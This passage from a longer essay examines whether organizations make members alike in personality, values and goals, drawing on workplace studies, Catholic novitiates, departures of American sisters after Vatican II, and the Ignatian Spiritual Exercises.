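The spread in managers' personality scores fell on three scales, as expected, and rose on the fourth. With groups of only 19, 42 and 26 managers, none of these differences was statistically significant. Denton also compared 15 of the chain's districts. In districts where managers had served longer on average, they were significantly more alike in judging–perceiving and significantly less alike in extraversion.

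He suggested that a quiet manager and a talkative one can run a bookshop equally well, so neither has a reason to leave. This is plausible, and it would mean that departures make staff alike only in qualities that affect how well they do the job or how comfortable they feel in it. But Denton studied only the managers who were still there. Perhaps the chain had hired more similar people five years earlier and more varied ones later.

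Oh and colleagues followed several samples over time and tried to separate the three steps. Selection contributed most to growing similarity within organizations, while attraction contributed most to the differences between them. Perhaps a firm's reputation determines what kinds of people apply, and its interviewers then turn away those who differ most from the rest. However, hiring can make staff more alike only in qualities that interviewers detect, just as a harsh selection course leaves goals varied if it measures them poorly. The staff in these samples converged most in extraversion, the one scale on which Denton's managers became more varied. This convergence may have occurred because extraversion is easy to notice in an interview, but it's also possible that firms differ in which traits they care about.

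Some of the similarity among a firm's staff may come from their occupation rather than from the firm. Accounting firms employ many accountants, and people who choose accountancy probably resemble each other before any firm hires them. Jackson and Chung warn that researchers who don't record people's occupations may attribute the effects of occupation to personality. The European study cites earlier work by Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones, which found that occupation had a larger effect than organization.

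*The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) compared personalities within and across occupations, using a survey that followed thousands of people in Germany from 2005 to 2017. Participants rated themselves from 1 to 7 on fifteen statements about their personality. The researchers added up the differences between each pair's answers, so a pair could be from 0 to 90 points apart. In 2005 the average pair was 23.43 points apart, and the average pair in the same occupation was 22.83 points apart, less than 3% closer.

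Rossetti and colleagues then tested what made people in similar occupations more alike. They rated the distance between two occupations from 0 (the same) to 4 (in different major groups). They couldn't separate attraction from selection, because both happen before someone starts work. But they could separate entry, which covers both, from exit and from socialization, the usual word in this research for formation.

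| Process | Whom they compared | Result for 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry (attraction and selection) | 5,332 people who joined an occupation | A pair 20 points further apart in personality joined occupations 0.03 steps further apart |
| Exit (attrition) | People who stayed in an occupation, with each other and with those who left it | Two stayers were 22.85 points apart, and a stayer and a leaver 22.90 |
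| Socialization (formation) | 6,275 people who stayed in their occupations | Pairs in the most distant occupations ended up 0.45 points further apart than pairs in the same one, after allowing for where they started |

All three results were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, and later periods showed similar results. But the effects are tiny, as the researchers acknowledge. The result for exit is also less certain than it seems, because the test treated more than a million pairs as independent, although they came from fewer than 11,000 people who each appeared in many pairs. Choosing, staying in and leaving an occupation do seem to sort and shape people, but each occupation still contains nearly the full range of personalities.

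### How firms teach a culture

Personality changes slowly in adults, so firms may have more success changing what new staff value and how they behave. In 1979 John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein set out the main choices an organization makes when it socializes recruits. Their list applies to armies and universities as well as companies.

| Choice | One option | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Recruits train together as a cohort | Each recruit learns alone |
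| Formal or informal | Training takes place apart from the job | Recruits learn while doing the job |
| Sequential or random | Recruits pass through known stages in order | The stages are unclear or keep changing |
| Fixed or variable | A timetable says when each stage ends | Recruits don't know when they will move on |
| Serial or disjunctive | An experienced member acts as a model | Recruits have no predecessor to copy |
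| Divestiture or investiture | The organization strips away part of the recruit's old identity | The organization welcomes the recruit as he or she is |

Van Maanen and Schein expected recruits to be most likely to take over a role unchanged when training was sequential, which gives them a clear path to follow; serial, which gives them someone to copy; variable, which leaves them unsure when they will be allowed to move on; and involved divestiture, which removes some of the habits that might have made them question the role. They offered this as a theory to test. It concerns how people perform a role, and someone can perform a role exactly as his predecessor did without caring what it is for.

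Divestiture has a drawback for companies, whose staff can leave more easily than soldiers can. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) note that employers need staff to behave in specified ways and even express particular emotions, but that people also want to express who they are. They think this tension is most likely when newcomers arrive.

Chatman followed new auditors from the time they joined their firms and found that those who went through the most vigorous socialization ended up fitting their firm's values better than those who did not. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's adjusted faster, and those with the closest match were more satisfied and stayed longer. Hiring, socialization and departures therefore all seem to have brought the staff's values closer to the firm's, although Chatman claimed only "some support" for each of these conclusions. The firms didn't assign socialization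 at random, so a keen recruit may go to more of the firm's events because he already likes what it stands for.

In 2009, De Cooman and colleagues published similar results from a two-year study of employees. According to *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, employees' values became more alike after they joined, and those who initially saw a poor match between their own values and the organization's were more likely to leave.

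### What employees' emails show

Chatman relied on what people reported about themselves. In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this by analysing 10.24 million internal emails from a midsized technology firm. They sorted words into categories, such as pronouns, swear words and expressions of emotion, and compared the kinds each employee sent to colleagues with the kinds colleagues sent back. The more similar these were, whatever the emails were about, the better they judged the employee to fit the culture. Repeating the comparison each month let them see people adapting.

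New employees who stayed at the firm tended to pick up their colleagues' language quickly. Those whom the firm later dismissed tended never to get very close to it. Those who quit had often adapted well at first, but their language drifted away from their colleagues' before they left. Employees who adapted quickly in the early months were less likely to be dismissed, but no less likely to quit.

*Enculturation Trajectories* can't establish by itself whether the drift means that the employee has stopped believing in the company, because language and belief may have different causes. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit* combined emails with a survey, again at a midsized technology firm, and separated two things that the word "fit" usually covers, which are whether an employee shares the firm's prevailing values and whether the employee correctly understands them. Sharing the values was related to whether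 people chose to leave, while understanding them was related to whether people wrote like their colleagues.

This helps explain the earlier pattern. An employee who reads the culture accurately can sound like an insider within months, which would protect him from dismissal, but he can still quit because he never cared about the firm's work. Since colleagues read the emails he sends them, matching their language there may be only compliance in Kelman's sense. It is therefore weak evidence that he shares their values, and even weaker evidence that he shares their goals.

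### What these measurements leave unknown about goals

Nearly all of this research measured personality, values or language, and people can match on all three while having different goals. Suppose Marta's firm employs two managers, Owen and Priya, who get the same scores on a personality questionnaire, both rank attention to detail as their top value, and write indistinguishable emails. Owen wants the firm to go on making boots that last thirty years, while Priya wants it to build a reputation that will fetch a high price when Marta sells. They will agree about almost everything for years, because careful work serves both goals. They will disagree when a buyer offers a great deal of money and plans to move production to a cheaper factory.

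The values that researchers study in companies often describe how to work more than what the work is for. In Chatman's line of research, participants typically sort statements about things such as taking risks, working in teams or paying attention to detail. Values are still closer to goals than personality is, and someone who ranks fairness or service to customers highly reveals something about the outcomes they want.

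The gap also affects negative results. The low agreement among the European managers counts against Schneider's prediction about personality, but it is almost no evidence of how similar their goals were.

Researchers could get closer by asking Owen and Priya, separately and in confidence, whether Marta should accept the buyer's offer. Seeing what each of them did when a real offer arrived would be better still. Companies face such choices fairly often, such as in takeovers, but the studies of attraction, selection and attrition described here did not use them.

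### Enthusiasm as part of the job

In the 1980s the sociologist Gideon Kunda spent about a year observing an engineering division of a large American computer company, which he called "Tech". In *Engineering Culture* (1992), he describes managers who deliberately used culture to control employees. They taught it in workshops for newcomers and repeated it in speeches, newsletters and slogans, hoping that engineers who identified with the company would work hard without close supervision. Kunda called this normative control, an attempt to direct people's work through what they think and feel.

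The engineers knew what the managers were doing. Many spoke the language of the culture fluently in meetings, then joked about it afterwards or described it as a performance. Some moved between commitment and irony within one conversation. Kunda found that they were expected to show enthusiasm but also to keep enough distance from it to seem like independent people. Their irony could even help the company, because a firm looks open-minded when it lets staff mock its slogans.

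This differs from ordinary preference falsification because many of the engineers scarcely hid their detachment from the company when they were with one another. It's also hard to tell how sincere that detachment was. An engineer who makes fun of the slogans and then works until midnight may believe in the company more than he likes to admit, or he may love the technical problem or fear for his career. Kunda studied one division of one company, so his study doesn't show how common such detachment is. But he watched people in public and private settings, and his account makes it hard to accept displays of enthusiasm as evidence that a firm's staff want what its managers want.

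### Strong cultures in stable and volatile markets

A strong culture may be partly an act, but it could still affect how well a company does. In *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002), Jesper Sørensen compared ratings of firms' culture strength with how much each firm's financial performance varied from year to year. The ratings came from an earlier survey in which executives judged other firms in their industry, for example on whether a firm's managers commonly spoke of its particular "style".

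Firms with strong cultures performed more reliably in relatively stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones. Sørensen argues that people who agree on how things should be done work consistently and are good at making small improvements, but are slower to notice when the whole approach has stopped working.

The ratings came from outsiders, so they reflect a firm's reputation for having a distinctive way of working. Sørensen did not measure what its staff wanted. His explanation also depends on staff agreeing about how to reach a goal. Bootmakers who agree that boots should be made of leather will struggle if a synthetic sole turns out to last longer, but those who agree only that boots should last thirty years can switch to it.

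## How religious novitiates test and form new members

Catholic religious orders spend years choosing among candidates, compared with three weeks for a special-forces course, and they also try to change the candidates. The main stage is the novitiate, a supervised trial period before a candidate takes vows. Benedict of Nursia described an early version around 530 in his Rule for monks in Italy, which Benedictine monasteries still follow.

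### Admission under the Rule of Benedict

Benedict wanted monks to make entry difficult. Under chapter 58 of his Rule (CCEL, *Of the Manner of Admitting Brethren*), a newcomer has to keep knocking for four or five days and bear harsh treatment patiently before the monks let him in. He spends a few days in the guest quarters, then moves in with the novices. A senior monk skilled at winning souls watches whether he "really seeketh God" and is eager for communal prayer, obedience and humiliations. The monks also warn him about the hardships ahead.

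After two months someone reads the novice the whole Rule and tells him to enter if he can keep it and to "depart freely" if he can't. If he stays, he hears it again six months later, and again four months after that. He makes his promise only after this third reading. He promises stability (remaining in the monastery), a reformed way of life and obedience. He writes out the promise, or makes his mark on it if he cannot write, and lays it on the altar. He gives all his property to the poor or to the monastery and exchanges his clothes for a monk's. The monks store his old clothes in case he leaves, but they keep the written promise even if he does.

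The knocking mainly tests patience, since a man running from his creditors could wait at the door as long as a man seeking God. The readings are a better test because each one gives the novice an informed chance to leave. Suppose 100 men become novices. Half steadily want the life and have a 95% chance of staying after each reading, while the other half are only briefly enthusiastic and have a 60% chance. After one reading, about 78 men remain, of whom 61% are steady. After three, about 54 remain, of whom 80% are steady. This assumes that the decisions are independent, but a novice's second decision gives the monks no new information if he stays because he would be embarrassed to change his mind.

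The novice keeps his property until he makes his promise, so for a year he can leave and still have something to live on. Staying during that year is better evidence of what he wants than staying after the promise, when he owns nothing and has sworn before God and the community never to leave.

A hard entry may also change the people who get through it. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some female students read obscene passages aloud to a male experimenter before they could join a discussion group. Other students read milder material or nothing. All of them then listened to a recording of a deliberately dull discussion, and those who had read the obscene passages liked it most. Aronson and Mills thought that people justify what they have suffered by valuing what they got for it. They measured only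 an immediate effect on liking a group, so their result doesn't show that a hard entry makes members share the group's goals for decades.

### The stages in current canon law

The Catholic Church now takes much longer to admit members. Under its 1983 Code of Canon Law, novices must be at least 17, and nobody may enter because of force or grave fear. Superiors must check each candidate's health, character and maturity, and may consult experts.

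| Stage | Rule of Benedict | Current canon law | What the order can learn | What may change in the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the novitiate | Four or five days at the door, a few days as a guest | Suitable preparation, with no fixed minimum; many orders require a period of candidacy, also called postulancy | Whether the person is persistent, healthy and free to enter | Expectations become more realistic |
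| Novitiate | A year | At least 12 months and at most two years, plus up to six months if superiors are in doubt | How the novice prays, takes direction and lives with others | New habits form and outside attachments weaken |
| Temporary vows | None | Normally three to six years, and no more than nine | Whether the conduct lasts during study and ordinary work | The person comes to think of himself or herself as a member |
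| Final vows | Promise at the end of the year | Perpetual vows, at 21 or older | Whether the commitment lasts for decades | Leaving becomes harder, and other careers recede |

Going from the start of the novitiate to perpetual vows therefore normally takes at least about four years, compared with one under Benedict. For contemplative nuns, the 2018 Vatican instruction *Cor Orans* requires at least nine years of initial formation in total. Orders can add their own tests. Jesuit novices, for example, make a month-long retreat based on the Spiritual Exercises of Ignatius of Loyola.

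Temporary vows let the order see how someone behaves after leaving the novice master's daily supervision. When the vows expire, the member can leave without asking for a dispensation, so the order learns some of the same things from a decision to continue as from a decision to stay after one of Benedict's readings.

Canon law also limits what superiors may find out. Because the director of novices judges whether novices are suited to the life, the director may not hear a novice's confession unless the novice freely asks in a particular case. Superiors may not press members to reveal their consciences. A novice can therefore tell a confessor about a doubt without the director learning of it. The order loses this information, but if the director could hear everything, novices would have a strong reason to hide their doubts from their confessors too.

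### How the parts of the novitiate work together

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the best-known account of such places in *Asylums* (1961). He used the term "total institution" for a place where many people in the same position live and work together, cut off from wider society, under a formal routine. His examples included prisons, mental hospitals, barracks and monasteries. People in a total institution sleep, work and relax in one place and under one authority, mostly alongside others doing the same thing, whereas most adults do these things in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. Newcomers lose the possessions, clothes and roles that had supported their sense of who they were, a process Goffman called mortification of the self.

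Benedict's rules for monks fit this description closely. *The Rule of St. Benedict*, as excerpted in Medieval Sourcebook, requires monks to pray together seven times a day and again at night. They sleep in one room if it is big enough, with the younger monks' beds among the elders' and a candle burning until morning. During reading hours, one or two elders walk round to catch anyone idling. No monk may own anything, even a pen.

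Each part makes the others more effective. Separation takes a novice away from people who knew him as a son or a blacksmith and might draw him back to that life. The common timetable leaves him little time to live differently, and anyone can notice if he misses prayers. Obedience gives him daily practice in setting his own preferences aside, and when he finds this hard, the novice master explains what the difficulty means. Silence keeps grumbling from spreading, but it also means that a novice with doubts rarely learns that others share them. He sees everyone else get up to pray and may conclude that only he has doubts.

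Benedict wanted inner conviction as well as outward conformity, and expected a humble monk to believe in his heart that he is worth less than everyone else. But Benedict also gives the fear of hell as one reason for instant obedience, and tells the monk to imagine himself already standing before God's judgment. This makes it difficult to use unobserved conduct as evidence of what a monk wants. A monk who is sure that God is always watching never thinks he is unobserved, so he may keep the rule when no one else is there because he fears punishment. His good conduct may well depend on his faith, even though it doesn't depend on any human supervisor.

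Goffman doubted that total institutions usually convert their inmates. He thought that some withdraw, some defy the staff, some settle in comfortably and some adopt the official view of themselves, but that many mix these responses to stay out of trouble. But he did his fieldwork in a mental hospital in Washington and knew monasteries mainly from books. Christie Davies (1989), in *Goffman's Concept of the Total Institution*, objected that Goffman had grouped together institutions that people enter and leave on very different terms. Susie Scott (2010), in *Revisiting the Total Institution*, described "reinventive institutions", which people join to become someone else and where members watch and correct one another.

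Novitiates are closer to Scott's description than to a locked ward. Novices cooperate with their formation, which probably makes it more effective but also makes its effect harder to measure, because a person who asks for humility training has already accepted much of what the order wants. American novitiates have also become less closed. Gautier and Do (2020), in *NRVC Studies Executive Summaries*, report that more than half of the responding orders and communities send their novices to a programme that also takes novices from other groups.

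### When candidates leave

Counting departures avoids some of the problems with asking people how committed they are. The Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate (CARA) at Georgetown University has twice surveyed American religious life for the National Religious Vocation Conference. In 2008, CARA sent questionnaires to 976 orders, provinces and monasteries and received 591 replies (Bendyna and Gautier, 2009, *2009 Study on Recent Vocations Executive Summary*).

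CARA asked superiors how many people had entered since 1990, how many of them remained, and at what stage the others had left. The full report, NRVC/CARA's *NRVC CARA Study on Recent Vocations*, gives an average retention rate of 48%. It also gives each stage's share of the departures, which is different from the chance of leaving at that stage, because fewer people reach the later stages. Combining these shares with the retention rate gives a rough estimate of the chance:

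| Stage | Share of all departures | Estimated departures per 100 entrants | Estimated share leaving, of those who reached the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidacy | 38% | 20 | 20% |
| Novitiate | 28% | 15 | 18% |
| Temporary vows | 29% | 15 | 23% |
| After final vows | 5% | 3 | 5% |

On these estimates, a person's overall chance of leaving is slightly higher under temporary vows than in candidacy, even though more people leave in candidacy. But temporary vows last at least three years, and a 23% loss over three years is about 8% a year. Unless candidacy lasts more than two years, a person is more likely to leave in any given month of candidacy than in a month under temporary vows.

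The estimates are crude. Only 76% of the responding institutes gave enough information to calculate retention, and the average gives a community of five the same weight as one of five hundred. Many of those who "remained" were still in training. Of the nearly 4,000 people CARA identified who were in formation or had taken final vows in the previous 15 years, at least 2,630 were in formation. They had not yet had time to leave at the later stages, so the true chances of leaving then are probably higher than the table shows. The figures also don't distinguish candidates who chose to leave from those the order sent away.

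Men and women tended to leave at different stages. Of the women who left, 44% did so during candidacy and 21% under temporary vows, compared with 34% of the men at each stage. CARA suggested that the timing of training for the priesthood might explain the difference.

The 2020 study again found candidacy the most common time to leave, though Gautier and Do's summary gives no percentages by stage. NRVC's *Religious Life Today* estimates that about 12,145 people had entered since 2003 and that roughly 31% "remained through final vows". That figure looks doubtful because Gautier and Do counted about 1,000 people who had taken perpetual vows in the previous 15 years and 2,471 who were still in formation, which together make 29% of 12,145. The 31% may include everyone who was still there, at whatever stage. The comparison is approximate because these counts omit the institutes that did not reply.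 The estimate of entrants is also uncertain, since NRVC also says that about 400 people begin each year, which would give only 6,000 in 15 years.

Both studies also surveyed new members, but only those who had stayed. In the 2020 survey, 86% said a desire for a deeper relationship with God had attracted them "very much". People who left might have given the same answer, so the figure can't explain why anyone stays.

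Most American women's orders belong to one of two associations of superiors, the Leadership Conference of Women Religious or the more traditional Council of Major Superiors of Women Religious. In 2008, 28% of the Council's orders had more than ten women in formation, compared with 1% of the Leadership Conference's. Yet CARA found no significant difference in retention between the two groups. Its report describes traditional orders as the most successful at both attracting and retaining members, but this comparison supports only the claim about attracting them. A stricter or more visible way of life may therefore have more effect on who applies than on who stays.

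### A novitiate that divided into factions

Novices also influence each other, sometimes in ways their superiors don't want. In the 1960s the sociologist Samuel Sampson lived in an American monastery while running experiments on vision there, and recorded how the novices got along. *A Novitiate in a Period of Change* (Sampson, 1968) describes a conflict that became serious.

The novices who had entered first, whom Sampson called the Loyal Opposition, defended the monastery's practices, while later arrivals, the Young Turks, questioned them. UCI's *Sampson's Monastary Data* also lists novices who took no side and others, the Outcasts, whom the group did not accept. According to R Documentation's *sampson*, a manual page for statistical software that includes the data, the monastery first expelled the three Outcasts and Brother Gregory, who led the Young Turks. Soon afterwards, five of the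 six remaining Young Turks left voluntarily. The three "waverers" followed, and eventually Brother Peter of the Loyal Opposition and the last Young Turk also left.

| Group | Novices | Expelled | Left later | Remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal Opposition | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Young Turks | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Waverers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Outcasts | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The four novices who remained, out of 18, had all defended the monastery's practices. Their agreement doesn't prove that its formation worked, because the other 14 had gone through it too and were no longer there.

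It's less clear why the others left. The five who went soon after Gregory may have shared his objections, or they may have been attached to him, which Kelman would call identification. The waverers had not joined the attack on the monastery's practices but left anyway, perhaps because most of their companions had gone. Separation from the outside world did not prevent the conflict or the departures, and novices who live, eat and pray together have few ways to avoid a persuasive brother.

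Sampson's evidence about the factions is weaker than his evidence about the departures. According to another R Documentation page, he collected most of the data on relationships after the breakup, apart from rankings of whom the novices liked at three different times. Men who have just seen their community collapse may remember it as more sharply divided than it was. He also studied only one novitiate, at a time when Catholic religious life everywhere was changing.

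### What fully formed sisters believed in 1967

Disagreement among novices is unsurprising because they are still being tested. The Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) led to a much larger test of people who had finished their formation. In its decree on religious life, *Perfectae Caritatis*, the council told orders to return to the spirit of their founders and adapt to modern conditions. The Vatican then instructed each order to consult its members, hold a special assembly and experiment with new rules.

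To prepare for this, the association of American women's superiors asked Marie Augusta Neal, a sociologist and a Sister of Notre Dame de Namur, to survey their members. Almost 140,000 sisters, more than three-quarters of those in the country, answered her Sisters' Survey in 1967. Neal used some of its more than 600 questions to separate what she called pre-Vatican and post-Vatican beliefs. Broadly, sisters with a pre-Vatican outlook thought of holiness as withdrawal from a dangerous world in preparation for heaven. Those with a post-Vatican outlook expected to find God by working in the world for justice. Neal found both outlooks among the sisters, and where a congregation's members stood on this scale was the best predictor of how far and how fast it changed its way of life.

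Most of these women had gone through years of the regime described above, with the same prayers and the same kind of novice mistress. Yet they disagreed about what their life was for, which suggests that formation had not given them all the same goals. Ann Carey, in *Sisters in Crisis* (1997), criticized the questions as slanted in favour of change. Slanted questions could move the average towards the post-Vatican end, but they don't so easily explain why women with similar training gave such different answers.

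The date of the survey is a bigger problem. By 1967 sisters had been reading and arguing about the Council for several years, and many had been to university. Some may have held their new beliefs for only a few months. The survey therefore can't show whether sisters already disagreed in 1960 but kept quiet, or agreed then and moved apart later. If they already disagreed, formation had produced only the appearance of agreement, and if they moved apart later, it had produced agreement that didn't last once members met different ideas.

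Large numbers of members then left. The number of sisters and nuns had peaked at about 180,000 in the mid-1960s, according to an address by the NRVC's director reported in Northland Catholic's *Recent Vocations to Religious Life* (2009). CARA counted about 161,000 in 1970 and 135,000 in 1975. Deaths and a collapse in recruitment explain part of the fall, but thousands of sisters were also leaving each year around 1970, including many under final vows.

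These departures are more informative than those of earlier decades because leaving had become easier. Dispensations were less shameful, and a sister with a teaching degree could support herself. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had left important roles, including other former nuns. She found that leaving usually began with private doubts, well before the person acted on them. People who have left may exaggerate how early they began to doubt. But if their memories are accurate, some nuns kept the convent timetable perfectly while wondering whether they belonged there.

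### Whether the orders changed instead of their members

A defender of the novitiate could answer that the orders had changed while the sisters had not. A woman who entered in 1950 to live apart from the world, in a habit and under a strict rule, might find herself twenty years later in a rented flat and ordinary clothes. If she then left, she would be following the goals her formation had given her. Rodney Stark and Roger Finke argue something similar in *Catholic Religious Vocations* (2000). The Second Vatican Council taught that all Christians are called equally to holiness. In their view, this removed the special standing that had justified the sacrifices of religious life, but still required celibacy and obedience.

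A departure does not always mean that formation failed, because some people who leave still hold the purposes they lived by. In 1970 about 300 Immaculate Heart sisters in Los Angeles, most of their community, gave up their vows after a dispute with the city's archbishop, who was resisting their reforms. They left the institution's authority but kept their goals, forming a lay community and carrying on much of the same work.

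Elected sisters debated and voted for most of the new rules, often after consulting everyone else, so the new goals came partly from members the old system had formed. Sisters in the same congregation also reacted differently to the same reforms. Some thought the reforms were a betrayal, others left because the reforms were too slow, and most stayed. Age and job prospects could explain much of the variation in who left, but they can't explain all of the variation in Neal's survey, because a sister of 65 with nowhere else to go could still say what she believed.

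Two sisters in the same religious order could have had different goals for years without finding out. Suppose Sister Agnes joined a teaching order to save her soul by prayer and self-denial, and Sister Joan joined it to educate poor children. They would have had no reason to disagree until an assembly proposed shortening the prayers so that sisters could run evening classes.

The number of such pairs is unknown, because nobody had given sisters a survey like Neal's before the Council. The detailed rules that made convents look united also left sisters few chances to find out whether they agreed with one another.

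## How the Ignatian Spiritual Exercises work on a person's choices

Jesuit novices make a month-long retreat as part of the probation described earlier. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the order, set out the method in *The Spiritual Exercises of St. Ignatius of Loyola* (1914 translation), a handbook mainly for the person directing the retreat. Pope Paul III approved it in 1548. The exercises are meant first to free the person making the retreat, called the exercitant, from "disordered" attachments, such as wanting a post for its income rather than for the good he could do in it, and then to help him choose how to live.

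The full Exercises take about thirty days. The exercitant leaves friends and business behind and prays for five separate hours a day, starting at midnight. The Exercises are divided into four "weeks", which the director lengthens or shortens depending on how quickly the exercitant finds what he is looking for.

| Week | What the exercitant contemplates | What he asks to feel |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sin, including his own, and hell | Shame and sorrow |
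| Second | The life of Christ up to Palm Sunday | Closer knowledge of Christ, so as to love and follow him more |
| Third | Christ's suffering and death | Grief that Christ suffers for his sins |
| Fourth | The Resurrection and Ascension | Joy with Christ |

The exercitant works hard to have the feelings the Exercises call for. In the first week he closes the blinds, avoids laughing and keeps away from happy thoughts, and in the third he has to force himself to weep. Feelings that take this much effort may be sincere, but they are weak evidence that a person's goals have changed.

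Twice a day he also examines his conscience. In the particular examen, he picks one fault, resolves on waking to avoid it, and counts his lapses after the midday meal and again after supper, marking each with a dot. Someone trying to stop interrupting people might mark six dots at midday and four at supper, then aim for fewer the next day. In the general examen, he thanks God, asks for help in recognizing his sins, reviews his thoughts, words and actions hour by hour, asks for pardon and resolves to improve. Unlike the compelled self-criticism at Yan'an in the 1940s, the record of dots can stay private, so he has little reason to falsify it. However, he can learn to interrupt people less without caring more about what they think.

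### A day spent on the Nativity

Suppose a bishop offers a benefice, a church post with a steady income, to Diego, a priest who teaches poor children. Diego wants the income, and he makes the Exercises before he answers. On the first day of the second week, he contemplates the Nativity at dawn.

The retreatant begins by asking that everything he intends and does may serve God. Then he recalls Mary and Joseph's journey to Bethlehem and pictures how long the road is, whether it is hilly, and how low the cave is. He asks to know Christ better. Next he imagines himself in the scene as a servant, attending to the family's needs and listening to what they say. He reflects that they endure all this so that Christ can be born in poverty and die on the cross for him. He ends by talking to Christ or Mary about whatever he feels, and says the Our Father.

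Afterwards Diego spends a quarter of an hour reviewing how it went. Perhaps he felt a warm love for Christ while serving the family, but became restless and dejected when he thought about their poverty. Ignatius calls the first state consolation and the second desolation. At the hour of Mass and again at Vespers, Diego repeats the contemplation and dwells on the points where his feelings were strongest. Before supper he goes through the scene with all five senses, even kissing in his imagination the places where the family walked and sat. If this works, by evening Diego sees poverty as something he would share with a person he loves, and no longer only as a loss of income.

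Diego tells the director about these changes of feeling. The director shouldn't pry into his private thoughts or sins, but needs to know enough to choose suitable exercises. If Diego feels nothing, the director asks whether he has been keeping to the timetable. If he is in desolation, the director encourages him. This gives Diego some reason to report the expected feelings.

The director explains each Gospel passage only briefly, because Ignatius thought people gain more from what they discover for themselves. So Diego may feel that an insight is entirely his own, even though the director chose the passage and the handbook specified what Diego should ask for.

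### What indifference means

Ignatius wanted people doing the Exercises to become "indifferent" to everything they are free to choose. They would care so much about serving God that they wouldn't prefer health to sickness, riches to poverty, honour to dishonour or a long life to a short one, unless one would serve God better.

Suppose Diego gives the benefice 6 points for how well he could serve God in it and 3 for comfort, and gives teaching 8 for service and 0 for comfort. If he counts both, the benefice scores higher, 9 to 8. If he becomes indifferent, he stops counting comfort, and teaching scores higher, 8 to 6. His motives have changed, but his opinion about how best to serve God has not.

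One meditation helps the person doing the Exercises recognize his own excuses. He imagines three pairs of men who have each acquired 10,000 ducats, partly for the wrong reasons, and want to be free of their attachment to the money. The first pair put off doing anything until they die. The second want to lose the attachment but insist on keeping the money. The third are willing to keep it or give it up, depending on which serves God better.

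Since Diego still wants the income, Ignatius has him push himself the other way by asking God to choose him for poverty, provided that this would serve God. He could overcorrect and turn down a post in which he would have done more good. Ignatius also describes a humility beyond indifference, in which a person prefers poverty whenever the options serve God equally, because Christ was poor. With this humility, Diego would choose teaching if his options scored the same.

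### How the exercitant makes the election

The choice is called the election, and a person can make it in three ways. In the first, God moves him so strongly that he cannot doubt what to do. In the second, he learns from his consolations and desolations over time, which Ignatius calls the discernment of spirits. He must never change an earlier decision while in desolation. Consolation can mislead him too, because an evil spirit may begin with good thoughts, so he checks the whole train of thought. He should distrust it if it ends in something worse than he had planned or takes away his peace.

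If neither of these settles the matter, he reasons about it calmly. Diego would proceed in this order:

1. He states the choice, which is whether to accept the benefice.
2. He reminds himself that his aim is to praise God and save his soul, and checks that he isn't already leaning one way.
3. He asks God to move his will towards the better option.
4. He lists the advantages and dangers of accepting, then those of declining. The income would let him help more families, for example, but he might grow fond of it.
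5. He follows the stronger reasons rather than his inclinations.
6. He takes his decision to God in prayer and asks him to confirm it.

Diego can also ask what he would advise a stranger to do, and what he will wish he had chosen when he is dying and on the Day of Judgment. If he would tell a stranger to keep teaching but still wants the benefice for himself, the income is probably influencing him.

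These are sensible checks on self-interest, and the one about the stranger would work for someone with no religion. The second step is the weak point because Diego has to judge whether he is indifferent, and people with a strong attachment may be the worst at noticing it.

### Personal discernment and obedience to the Church

In the fifteenth of the handbook's opening notes, Ignatius forbids the director to push Diego towards poverty, a vow or any particular way of life. A priest may urge suitable people to enter religious life outside the retreat, but during it the director should stand "in the centre like a balance" and leave God to deal directly with the exercitant. In the fourteenth note, Ignatius tells the director to warn a fervent exercitant against hasty vows. A recruiter who followed both notes would lose some candidates, but those who did join would be more likely to want the life.

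The handbook is less neutral than the director. It has exercitants pray to be chosen for poverty, and one of the rules near the end is to praise religious orders and virginity more than marriage. A Jesuit novice has also applied to the order before he makes the Exercises, so everyone around him expects a particular answer even if the director never hints at it.

The rules for thinking with the Church limit him further by requiring him to be ready to obey the Church in everything and to look for reasons to defend its precepts, never to attack them. Under the thirteenth rule, he must believe that "the white which I see, is black, if the Hierarchical Church so decides it". Yet the rest of the book has him pay close attention to what he himself sees and feels.

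Ignatius says the two should never conflict because the same Spirit guides both the soul and the Church. The election also covers only options that the Church permits, so Diego may teach or take the benefice, but he can't conclude that he should leave the priesthood, because ordination is permanent. If his prayer seemed to lead him to reject a doctrine, he would have to attribute that to an evil spirit or his own mistake, so nothing he experienced on the retreat could count as evidence against the Church. He could still criticize bad superiors, but only to people able to correct them, since criticizing them publicly would cause scandal.

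The Exercises therefore aim at uniform doctrine and a shared purpose, while letting people choose different lives. One person might marry and another become a Jesuit, and they could still have the same goal if each had honestly worked out how to serve God best. But "serving God" is vague enough to hide the kind of disagreement that divided Sister Agnes and Sister Joan. Indifference would not remove that disagreement, since both sisters could be completely indifferent to money and still disagree.

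### Experiments on imaginative prayer

*Lord, Teach Us to Pray* (Luhrmann, Nusbaum and Thisted, 2013) reports the cognitive results of a randomized trial of prayer that uses the imagination. *Prayer as Inner Sense Cultivation* (Luhrmann and Morgain, 2012) describes the trial's design and what participants said in interviews. The main comparison involved 104 people, mostly from four evangelical churches near San Francisco. Fifty-six listened to recordings of a Bible passage followed by an invitation to imagine themselves in the scene, using all their senses, and talk to Jesus. The other 48 listened to lectures on the Gospels. The researchers asked both groups to do this for half an hour a day, six days a week, for four weeks.

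Afterwards, the prayer group reported more vivid mental images. They were also better at spotting letters that flashed by and at a task that required mental images. The outcome report on the grant behind the trial, reproduced by Grantome, says only that they "possibly" used mental imagery more.

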